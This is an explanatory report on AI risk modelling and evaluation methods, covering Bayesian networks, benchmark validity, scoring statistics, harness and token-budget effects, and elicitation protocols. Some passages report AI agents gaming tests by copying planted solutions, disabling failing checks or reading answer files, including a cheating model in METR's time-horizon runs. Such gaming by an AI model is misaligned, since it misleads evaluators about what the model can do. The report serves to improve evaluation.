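A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts. An arrow runs from each fact to those that depend on it, and the modeller states how likely each fact is given the facts that point to it. The network can therefore represent causes that affect several steps, such as an attacker's skill.

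In another invented example, an attack has two steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so treating the steps as independent gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of completing both. The actual chance is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 41%. It is higher because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled and will probably complete the second too.

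New evidence can also update the network's estimates. A defender who sees an intruder complete the first step can raise the estimated chance that the intruder is skilled from 50% to 90%, and the estimated chance that the second step succeeds from 50% to 82%.

Murray's team already uses a simple Bayesian network to combine its estimates, and asks for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. That deals with part of the problem in the two-step example. But the team does not model every connection. For example, it estimates the number of attackers and the chance of success separately, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed.

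*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which Krystal Jackson wrote with another group, uses a network to represent the conditions that determine whether a threat has crossed a level at which a government or company should act. This covers more than the steps of a single attack. The conditions include defences, so the network can show AI helping both attackers and defenders at the same time.

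Jackson and colleagues, who include people from both research groups, compared the two approaches in their 2026 workshop paper. A scenario model gives a detailed picture of an attack and shows which step a safeguard should target. A network for setting thresholds gives up some of that detail to represent how the parts of the whole system relate. Its weakness is that the number of probabilities it needs can grow exponentially. The modeller needs 32 probabilities for a single fact that depends on five others, each either true or false, and 1,024 if it depends on ten.

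A standard network also cannot contain loops, meaning that its arrows cannot lead back to where they started. It therefore cannot show how a defender's response may change an attacker's plan, which then changes the defender's next response. Most scenario models have a similar problem because they describe one likely attack against a fixed defence. Jackson and colleagues mention simulating attackers and defenders who react to each other, or replacing the risk models often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has enough resources to keep up.

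They expect governments to need several risk models. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. There are no past predictions of AI catastrophes to score, so the weights would be matters of judgement. Agreement between risk models would be reassuring only if their builders had not relied on the same experts and benchmarks.

### Problems that nobody has solved

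Combining different kinds of evidence is one of the hardest problems. Jackson and colleagues say that there is no principled way yet to choose between benchmarks, incident records and expert judgements, or to combine them. Even two benchmarks are difficult to combine, because experts who consider five levels of performance on each have to judge 25 combinations instead of 5. Murray and colleagues therefore used one benchmark for each quantity.

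Public lists of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped to exploit them, even when other sources confirm that it did. As AI becomes a normal part of criminals' work, it will become harder to find recent attacks carried out without it. Modellers will then have no up-to-date baseline for measuring AI's effect unless they run their own trials.

The choice of scenarios is also still a weak point. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, though they think this is acceptable for a twelve-month forecast. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially because what a frontier system can do depends on how people instruct it and which tools they connect to it. They also find that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

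Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems by whether the obstacle is a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to do what people already agree on. The distinction matters to a government deciding what to fund or require. Research might produce a better way of combining evidence, but an organisation can write down how people could misuse its system without waiting for more research.

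### The case against numbers

The most common complaint about these estimates is that they look more certain than they are. An estimate of £27 million may depend on several guesses, but a reader who sees only the total could mistake it for a measurement.

Another complaint is that experts are poor judges of their own uncertainty. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. Nobody can check this for attacks using AI models that don't exist yet, so Murray and colleagues used a weaker test in their cyber study. Experts have reason to give a wider range when their best guess is far from everyone else's, and the study measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's widest ranges always went with their most unusual guesses, and 0 would mean no relationship. The nine experts' correlations ranged from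 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38.

Some of the experts were surely too confident or not confident enough, but the measure cannot show whether the group as a whole was right. Some answers also suggested carelessness or fatigue. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

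Experienced general forecasters might do better. Jackson and colleagues report that they can sometimes compete with specialists, but it is unclear whether this holds for a question as technical as how much an AI model helps with one step of an attack. Simulated experts are cheaper, but using them means asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are. Its answers will reflect its training, and a more capable model might have its own reasons to mislead.

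Defenders of numbers reply that officials still guess when they leave numbers out. An official who decides that an AI model gives criminals "significant" help has made some judgement about how many criminals there are, what they could do before and how much damage they cause. Other people cannot easily see or correct that judgement. If two officials put the chance of a step at 0.3 and 0.6, they at least know what they disagree about and what evidence might settle it.

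Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays the same, its builders have to explain why. Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI models can solve nearly all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. It would still be hard to prove that AI caused it, because AI models and criminal methods would both have changed by then.

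The reply is a convincing reason to write the numbers down, but a much weaker reason to treat the total as a measurement, because putting a number on a guess does not make it more accurate.

### How developers' own frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

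The assessors counted risk modelling as part of risk identification, along with classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. The median score for risk identification was 16%. A developer that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 47%, so most of them could improve considerably by adopting practices that others already use. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without that definition even a good estimate of harm would be hard to act on.

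The assessors, who worked at SaferAI, were independent of the developers but not neutral about methods. Some of them also helped to write the six-step method, so their criteria unsurprisingly favour explicit risk modelling. They scored developers' written commitments, not their practice. A developer that kept a careful risk model private could therefore have scored badly, but a government that had only the published framework would have no estimate to check.

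## When a test measures what it claims to measure

The cyberattack models described above use an AI model's results on hacking exercises to estimate the chance that a criminal succeeds. That estimate will be wrong if the exercises measure the wrong skill or if luck adds 20 points to a score.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. External validity means that a result holds in real use, while internal validity and reproducibility are qualities of the test itself.

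### Validity, reliability and reproducibility

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality, or construct, that it claims to measure. The construct is often abstract, such as "reasoning", so testers have to choose tasks that stand in for it. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions developed by the company Scale AI and the US testing body CAISI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale researcher says the team wanted to study how much an AI model could help a novice. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and with 600 questions chance could explain only about 4 points either way. But the test, as FedScoop describes it, doesn't measure what a novice does with the answers, so the scores are weak evidence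 of how much the models help novices, like the virology results described earlier.

Internal validity means that a result has the cause the tester thinks it has. Suppose a programming test is made from a real company's work, but somebody has left the solution in a nearby folder. The test has good construct validity because its tasks represent a programmer's job well, but an AI agent that copies the solution will get full marks without programming anything. NAAIMES lists this as a known problem, along with agents that search for the answers online or disable the checks that their code fails.

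A test is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, and their answers can vary even when testers turn that randomness off, for example because of how a provider groups requests on its computers. A long simulated cyberattack may represent a real attack well, but a single run is a very unreliable measure. A quiz with one-word answers is more reliable but may represent a real attack poorly.

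Separately, an AI agent can be unreliable at its work. One agent might solve the same half of the tasks every time, while another has an even chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both score 50% on average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into agent reliability to argue that accuracy alone doesn't capture this difference.

Reproducibility means that another team can follow the description of a test and get the same result. The team needs the exact version of the AI model, the settings, the code and preferably the full logs. It also needs the questions, which testers often have good reason to keep secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, started a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on data that developers never see, so that nobody can train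 a model on it. This secrecy protects internal validity but makes the tests less reproducible, because NIST can repeat them but outsiders cannot check them independently.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers justify their benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

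| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality that the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Any evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

A definition is less useful if other researchers reject it, and 47.8% of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no generally accepted meaning, so two benchmarks for it could rank the same AI models in opposite orders and each be correct under its own definition.

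The choice of questions can also distort a result. In 12.3% of the articles, the researchers took all their questions from datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so an AI model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

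Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of "logical reasoning", which people also use it to measure. AI models do markedly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because some had been trained on the originals. This is called contamination, and it means that a high score on the original questions may partly reflect memory.

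The counts in the table also contain errors. Two reviewers each read the same 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers evidently found some of the questions hard to answer consistently. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the 16% figure is weak evidence of how often government institutes calculate uncertainty. It does show that risk modellers who pick a benchmark from the academic literature usually have to calculate the uncertainty themselves.

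### Errors in respected tests

Some of the best-known benchmarks have contained many mistakes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems in the collection. Few people can check problems this hard, which may be one reason the errors lasted.

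A wrong answer key changes a score, though not every error in a problem does. Suppose a fifth of a test's answer keys are wrong. An AI model that solves 90% of the problems will score 72%, and one that solves 50% will score 40%. The stronger model loses more points, so the gap between the two shrinks from 40 points to 32. Someone who used these scores to estimate how fast AI is improving would underestimate the rate.

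SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software problems by running test code on each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that AI models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed test code that rejected correct solutions.

Those 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI picked them because models failed them, so the 59.4% would be a poor estimate for the rest. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If the tests rejected every correct solution to those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

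The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. The two faults don't simply cancel, because test code that accepts only one way of writing a fix will reject an original solution and accept a remembered one. The test may therefore favour a model that remembers the fix over one that is better at programming. OpenAI had an interest in the audit's result because the test ranked its own products, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, so the criticism doesn't depend on OpenAI alone.

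Errors can also enter after a test, when the results are analysed. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) corrected METR's calculation, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20% although the agents' performance had not changed. Two months earlier, *Time Horizon 1.1* had estimated that horizons were doubling every 89 days. At that rate, a 20% reduction amounts to about a month of progress. This is small relative to the trend over several years, but it could matter a good deal for a rule that takes effect at a particular value.

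### How to score a cheat

The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In June 2026 METR gave the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and the tasks were the same.

Scoring rules can have this much influence because testers can reasonably treat a cheated attempt in at least three ways. In an invented example, an agent makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in 8, cheats in 6 and fails in 6. If testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is 40%. If they exclude the cheated attempts, it is 8 out of 14, or 57%. If they count cheating as success, it is 70%. A time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the agent's time horizon under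 the first rule and shorter than it under the other two.

None of the rules is right for every purpose. An agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make it look less capable than it is. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may cheat mostly on the tasks it can't do. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the trick would also work outside the test, as finding a safe's combination on a note would, and reading the tester's answer file would not.

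For a risk model, the attempts in which the agent cheated are also evidence about its propensities, and a single number for ability leaves that evidence out. METR said that the June figures were not robust, and it had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Two of the three values are far above that limit. An official could reasonably conclude that the model can do some very long tasks, but could not reasonably use 71 hours as an estimate.

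The practical remedy is to read what the agent did. NAAIMES recommends reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and using AI models to search the rest for cheating. Testers need to check those searches against human judgement on a sample. They can also prevent some cheating by cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it.

### How far chance can move a score

Even a test without mistakes uses a limited number of tasks. Suppose an AI model solves 50 out of 100 independent tasks. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary from one such set of tasks to another, is

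√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 40% to about 60%. If testers repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

Tasks are often not independent. A set of 100 might consist of ten families of ten, each built around one kind of software flaw. If the correlation within a family is 0.3, a model that solves one task has a 65% chance of solving another from the same family instead of 50%. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor of

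1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 3.7, to about plus or minus 19 points, so the 100 tasks give about as much precision as 27 independent ones would. A developer could write ten variations of each task and advertise a test ten times as long, but its precision would improve much less than the length suggests.

Expensive tests give less precise results because testers run them only a few times. In tests on a cyber range, a mock computer network for practising attacks, an older AI model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs and a newer one in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence interval for the older model's success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The interval for the newer model is about 26% to 88%.

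The intervals overlap a great deal, but two results can differ convincingly even when their intervals overlap a little, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance would produce a gap of three or more, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The results alone therefore don't show whether the newer model is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each model.

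Testers can compare two models more precisely when both attempt the same tasks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that *evalstats*, a statistics package for AI evaluation, favours such comparisons because they cancel out variation that the two models share. Suppose one model solves 70 of 100 tasks and another solves 78. If testers treat the scores as unrelated, the 8-point difference has an uncertainty interval from about −4 to 20, so the models might be equally good. But if both models got the same result on 90 tasks, and only the second solved nine of the other ten, comparing the results task by task narrows the interval to about 2 to 14 points without any new tests.

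Adding more tasks won't remove a bias in the grading. Testers increasingly use language models to mark written answers, and the UK AI Security Institute cites studies in which these graders gave higher marks to longer answers and to AI models from their own family. If a grader adds 5 points to one developer's models, their scores will be inflated by 5 points whether the test has 100 tasks or 10,000, and the tester will be more confident in the result from the larger test. Money for more tasks would be much better spent on comparing the grader's marks with people's marks on a sample of answers.

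### Models that learn from the structure of a test

The calculations above treat a test as a single set of tasks. A real evaluation has layers, with several attempts at each task, tasks grouped by topic, and topics grouped into broader skills. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates all these layers together.

Suppose an AI model succeeds on about half of all the tasks in an evaluation. One topic has only 4 tasks, and the AI model solved all of them. Another has 100, and it solved 80. Taken separately, the estimates are 100% and 80%. A hierarchical model treats the overall average as additional evidence about each topic. If that evidence is worth as much as 6 tasks with 3 successes, the estimates become

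(4 + 3) ÷ (4 + 6) = 70%

(80 + 3) ÷ (100 + 6) = 78%

The small topic's estimate moves a long way toward the average while the large topic's barely moves, so their order changes. This method is called partial pooling. I chose the weight of 6 tasks for the example, but a hierarchical model estimates the weight from the data. If success varies greatly between topics, the average is less useful for estimating any one topic, so the model gives it less weight.

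Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI evaluations in *HiBayES*, a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a stated range of plausible values and updates that range with the test results. They argue that it copes with small tests, including ones with fewer than 20 data points, for which common methods are unreliable. This matters because, as they note, a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The institute tried the method on GAIA, a set of tasks for agents. Models solved many of these tasks either every time or never, a pattern that simple methods handle badly. More reasoning effort improved the results of some models but not all.

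Luettgau and colleagues also use a hypothetical danger threshold of 25% correct answers to explain why a score needs a range. Few people would call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. On a test of 1,000 questions, either score has an interval of almost 3 points each way. If every true rate seemed equally likely before the test, a score of 25.1% would mean about a 54% chance that the true rate is above the threshold, and a score of 24.9% would mean about a 48% chance. With these figures, an official who has to choose can at least see that the two scores provide nearly the same evidence.

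Partial pooling can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. If an AI model is exceptionally good at one kind of attack, and the test has only four tasks of that kind, the hierarchical model will pull the estimate down towards the AI model's results on other topics. The estimates may be more accurate on average across many topics but too low for the topic that matters most. With so little data, the starting range also strongly affects the estimate. *evalstats* does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. This rule is cautious, but it leaves a government without statistics for an expensive test that it could run only ten times. Publishing the raw results next to the estimate would let readers judge how much of the estimate came from the other topics.

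#### NIST's two documents

NIST has addressed measurement in two publications that have similar document numbers but different status. One of them, AI 800-2, describes voluntary good practices for automated benchmarks, from choosing the objective to reporting the results. NIST announced it as a first draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. NAAIMES still linked to that draft in July, so NIST had probably not replaced it by then.

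NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) summarises the main distinction in AI 800-3, a report on statistics, which is between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Risk modellers nearly always want generalized accuracy, because criminals won't limit themselves to the questions on the test.

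How much a tester learns by repeating questions depends on how much the AI model's answers vary. Suppose a model scores 50% on a 100-question test. If it always gets the same half right, asking every question ten times adds no information. The interval for generalized accuracy stays at about 10 points each way, and the tester needs new questions to narrow it. If each answer is like a coin toss, ten repetitions narrow the interval to about 3 points each way.

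NIST found both patterns when it analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. In one comparison, the models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on a repeated question were more consistent for tables than for logic, but their success varied more from one table question to another than from one logic question to another. NIST separated these kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which are hierarchical models of the same broad type as those in HiBayES. When their assumptions hold, these mixed models usually give narrower intervals than simple averages do.

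The analysis also found a possible fault in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The difficulty ratings that its writers gave the questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for AI models, or perhaps the ratings are wrong for people too. In either case, it would be unwise to conclude that an AI model has reached expert level because it correctly answers the questions labelled "expert".

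### What government institutes have agreed

NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in 2025 and published eight points of agreement in February 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that testers should state their objective before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check the quality of their results, and include uncertainty estimates. The members also agreed that testers should report each evaluation separately and write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them.

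Five questions remained open, including whether evaluations should use risk models at all. Some people at the meetings noted that not every evaluation measures risk. For example, a test that only compares two chatbots does not. But a score that triggers a safeguard still needs a risk model, as explained earlier. The other four questions were what to prioritize when resources are short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone.

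The network's first guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul in July. It partly answers the question about risk models. When a benchmark measures a quality only indirectly, NAAIMES advises testers to justify the connection with threat models and specialist knowledge. It also advises them to inspect questions by hand, choose the number of questions with a calculation like the one that gave 42 runs above, and keep full logs.

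Making a test score less biased can also make it much less precise. Testers who adjust their instructions to get the best from an AI model should use different questions for the final score, since the adjustments may suit only the questions they were tried on. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test. With 100 questions in all, that leaves about 25, and a score of 50% then has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. NAAIMES adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so the solution is a larger set.

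The guidance leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and propensities, studies of human uplift, and the interpretation of results, which are the areas that a risk model for cyberattacks or biological weapons needs most. Governments have therefore agreed on a good deal about how to run an automated question-and-answer test, but on much less about what a high score means for the public.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports individual members' answers to some of the open questions. The Canadian institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but keeping dangerous data secret. The French institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. The network plans to work on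 agents next.

### Whether rigour takes too long

Developers and some officials can object that careful tests are too slow. A government that spends three months on a test may produce an accurate description of an AI model that its developer has already replaced. By then, people are already using the new model without an official assessment, so a rough answer in the first week might have protected them better.

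The objection is strongest for work that needs the finished AI model. Testers have to run the model, try to draw out its abilities and read the transcripts. At $300 each, the 42 runs from the example above would cost about $12,600. That is affordable for one task, but 50 such tasks would cost $630,000, and reading the transcripts might take longer than the runs.

Testers can do much of the other work before the AI model arrives, including defining what they want to measure, checking the answer keys, looking for loopholes and deciding how to score cheating. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which includes approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report in advance. Testers could have found the errors in FrontierMath and in the test code of SWE-bench Verified without waiting for a new model. But this preparation goes out of date, because a test stops distinguishing between AI models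 once they all do well on it.

Governments can sometimes delay the release of a model. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Axios reported that one reason was to give the government time to finish its testing framework. Such a delay hurts the developer and people who would have benefited from the model.

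As with the £10 million safeguard described earlier, a rough result is enough when it is far from the point where the decision changes. Suppose a safeguard becomes necessary if an AI model's true success rate is above 25%. If the model solves 15 of 20 independent tasks in a quick test, the exact interval is about 51% to 91%, which is entirely above the threshold. If it solves 6, the interval is about 12% to 54%, and officials need either more tasks or a rule for acting when the result is uncertain. A score far from the threshold doesn't make a quick test safe to use if the answer key is faulty or the model can open the answer file, since the fault may have produced that score.

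## Why a test may miss what a model can do

If an AI model solves 15 of 20 hacking tasks without cheating, testers know that it can do tasks of that kind. If it solves only 2, they know much less, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have given it confusing instructions, poor tools or too little time. A capability score is therefore best read as a lower bound, since testers who tried harder might get a higher score from the same model.

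A test score isn't a strict lower bound on a model's ability, because luck, cheating and remembered answers can inflate it. Testers can catch many of these false successes by reading transcripts, but they can't tell for certain from a failed attempt what the model would have done with better tools.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability after its developer has trained it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, reports research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. Testers can change many things:

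| What testers can change | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Clearer wording, or advice to split the task into parts |
| Tools and surrounding software | A command line, a web browser, a way to keep notes during long tasks |
| Number of attempts | With a 10% chance per attempt, a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time |
| Computing budget | Room to explore, check the work and recover from mistakes |
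| Fine-tuning, which is further training | Fewer refusals and better use of the tools |
| The testers' skill and time | More problems found and fixed before the final run |
| Access to the model | A version without safeguards, or permission to fine-tune |

The 65% in the third row is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a network will usually know, but a novice choosing among ten sets of laboratory instructions may not.

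Small changes in wording can also shift a score a lot, according to *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The score can even depend on which company hosts the model. NAAIMES warns that these companies may limit how much text a model can take in, or store its weights less precisely to save money. It advises testers to do a small run first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's published scores.

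### One AI model with two scores

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects an AI model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

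ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's models. From one request to the next, it keeps only the notes the model wrote. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of a long conversation, so the model can build on earlier work.

ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting, and the two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness. More reasoning didn't always help in the standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with none and 17.5% with a little. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a tester could not have found the higher score just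 by spending more money in the standard harness.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding a harness that suited its model, but ARC Prize did the September comparison itself.

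Both of Astra's scores are useful if readers know what each one measures. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, while the published comparison implied about thirteen times.

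The higher score is probably more relevant to a risk model, since a customer who builds on OpenAI's service can presumably switch on the same features. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the 37-point gap is a poor guide to how much a better harness would raise scores on a biology test. But a government with a threshold at 80% would have made opposite decisions about the same AI model depending on which score it used.

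### What a larger computing budget adds

Testers usually stop an AI agent after it has used a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Until late 2025, raising this limit rarely changed the result much, because agents tended to lose track of what they were doing. AISI and the security company Irregular then tested newer models on hacking tasks with much higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

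Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates what this could mean for a threshold with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, with a gain of a little over 5 points for each. If the pattern continued, the rate would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens, which nobody could tell from the 2-million-token test alone.

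AISI's mid-2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measured models' time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The effect is so large partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. One of AISI's mock company networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. No AI model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed a test that stopped at 10 million, including those that could complete the attack with more.

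Small token budgets also make AI progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Across the past year's releases, AISI found that the improvement trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

These results come mostly from hacking tasks, where an agent can try something and see whether it worked. AISI also found gains in software engineering and mathematics, but on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, because in the March study AISI could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's and ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely.

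Testers still have to stop raising the budget at some point. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, 100 attempts at $1 each produce one success, so a success costs $100. At $10 each, 100 attempts produce 30 successes, at about $33 per success. At $40 each, 100 attempts produce 35 successes, at about $114 per success. An attacker with limited money might choose the $10 budget because it has the lowest cost per success. But testers who stopped there would underestimate what the model can do, because the larger budget raises the success rate from 30% to 35%.

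The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests frontier models at several token budgets and tries to find the point where extra tokens stop helping, but it doesn't always succeed. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

### How AISI organises an elicitation experiment

AISI's protocol is a checklist that its researchers wrote because elicitation methods were inconsistent and it was hard to apply the lessons of one experiment to another. Testers first measure the model's baseline performance, before they try to improve it. They choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. Then, to improve the model's performance, they fix glaring failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking the model to reason step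 by step. Finally, they record the results in a standard format, including the attempts that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Testers who adjust their instructions need different questions for the final score, because tuning on the test questions can produce a large false gain. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good wordings on the same 24 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. If chance affects each wording's score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. The team could report that as a 19-point improvement, but with new questions the score would fall to about 50%.

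AISI's checklist therefore includes preventing data leakage, which means that nothing from the final test should influence the tuning. The protocol splits the questions into three parts. Testers first explore with two to five questions, reading the model's answers closely, and then use a second set to compare instructions and settings. The third part is the final test, which NAAIMES recommends setting aside, and nobody on the team should look at its questions until the tuning is over.

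Elicitation takes skill that a checklist can't replace. AISI describes it as partly a craft and considers its advice on the more intuitive parts likely to change. Two competent teams could follow the same protocol and still get different scores from the same model.

The protocol's public summary doesn't explain in detail which failures testers should repair, but an older set of guidelines from METR (2024) does. METR considers a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds when a little fine-tuning would remove the refusal. Testers should repair these failures even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success. If the model instead misunderstands a difficult technical idea, testers should try to improve its performance on the practice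 tasks but not repair any such failure in the final test.

Some fixes help an agent on one task but hurt it on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task, but the same checking may prevent an error on another. METR lets testers either repair such a failure in the final test or try to solve it beforehand on the practice tasks.

How evaluators count refusals can change a score considerably. Suppose a model solves 6 of 20 tasks, refuses 5 and gets 9 wrong. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 55% if they count as successes. The second figure is probably too high, because a model that stops refusing may still get the task wrong. Getting the model to stop refusing and then repeating the 5 tasks would give much better evidence of what it can do.

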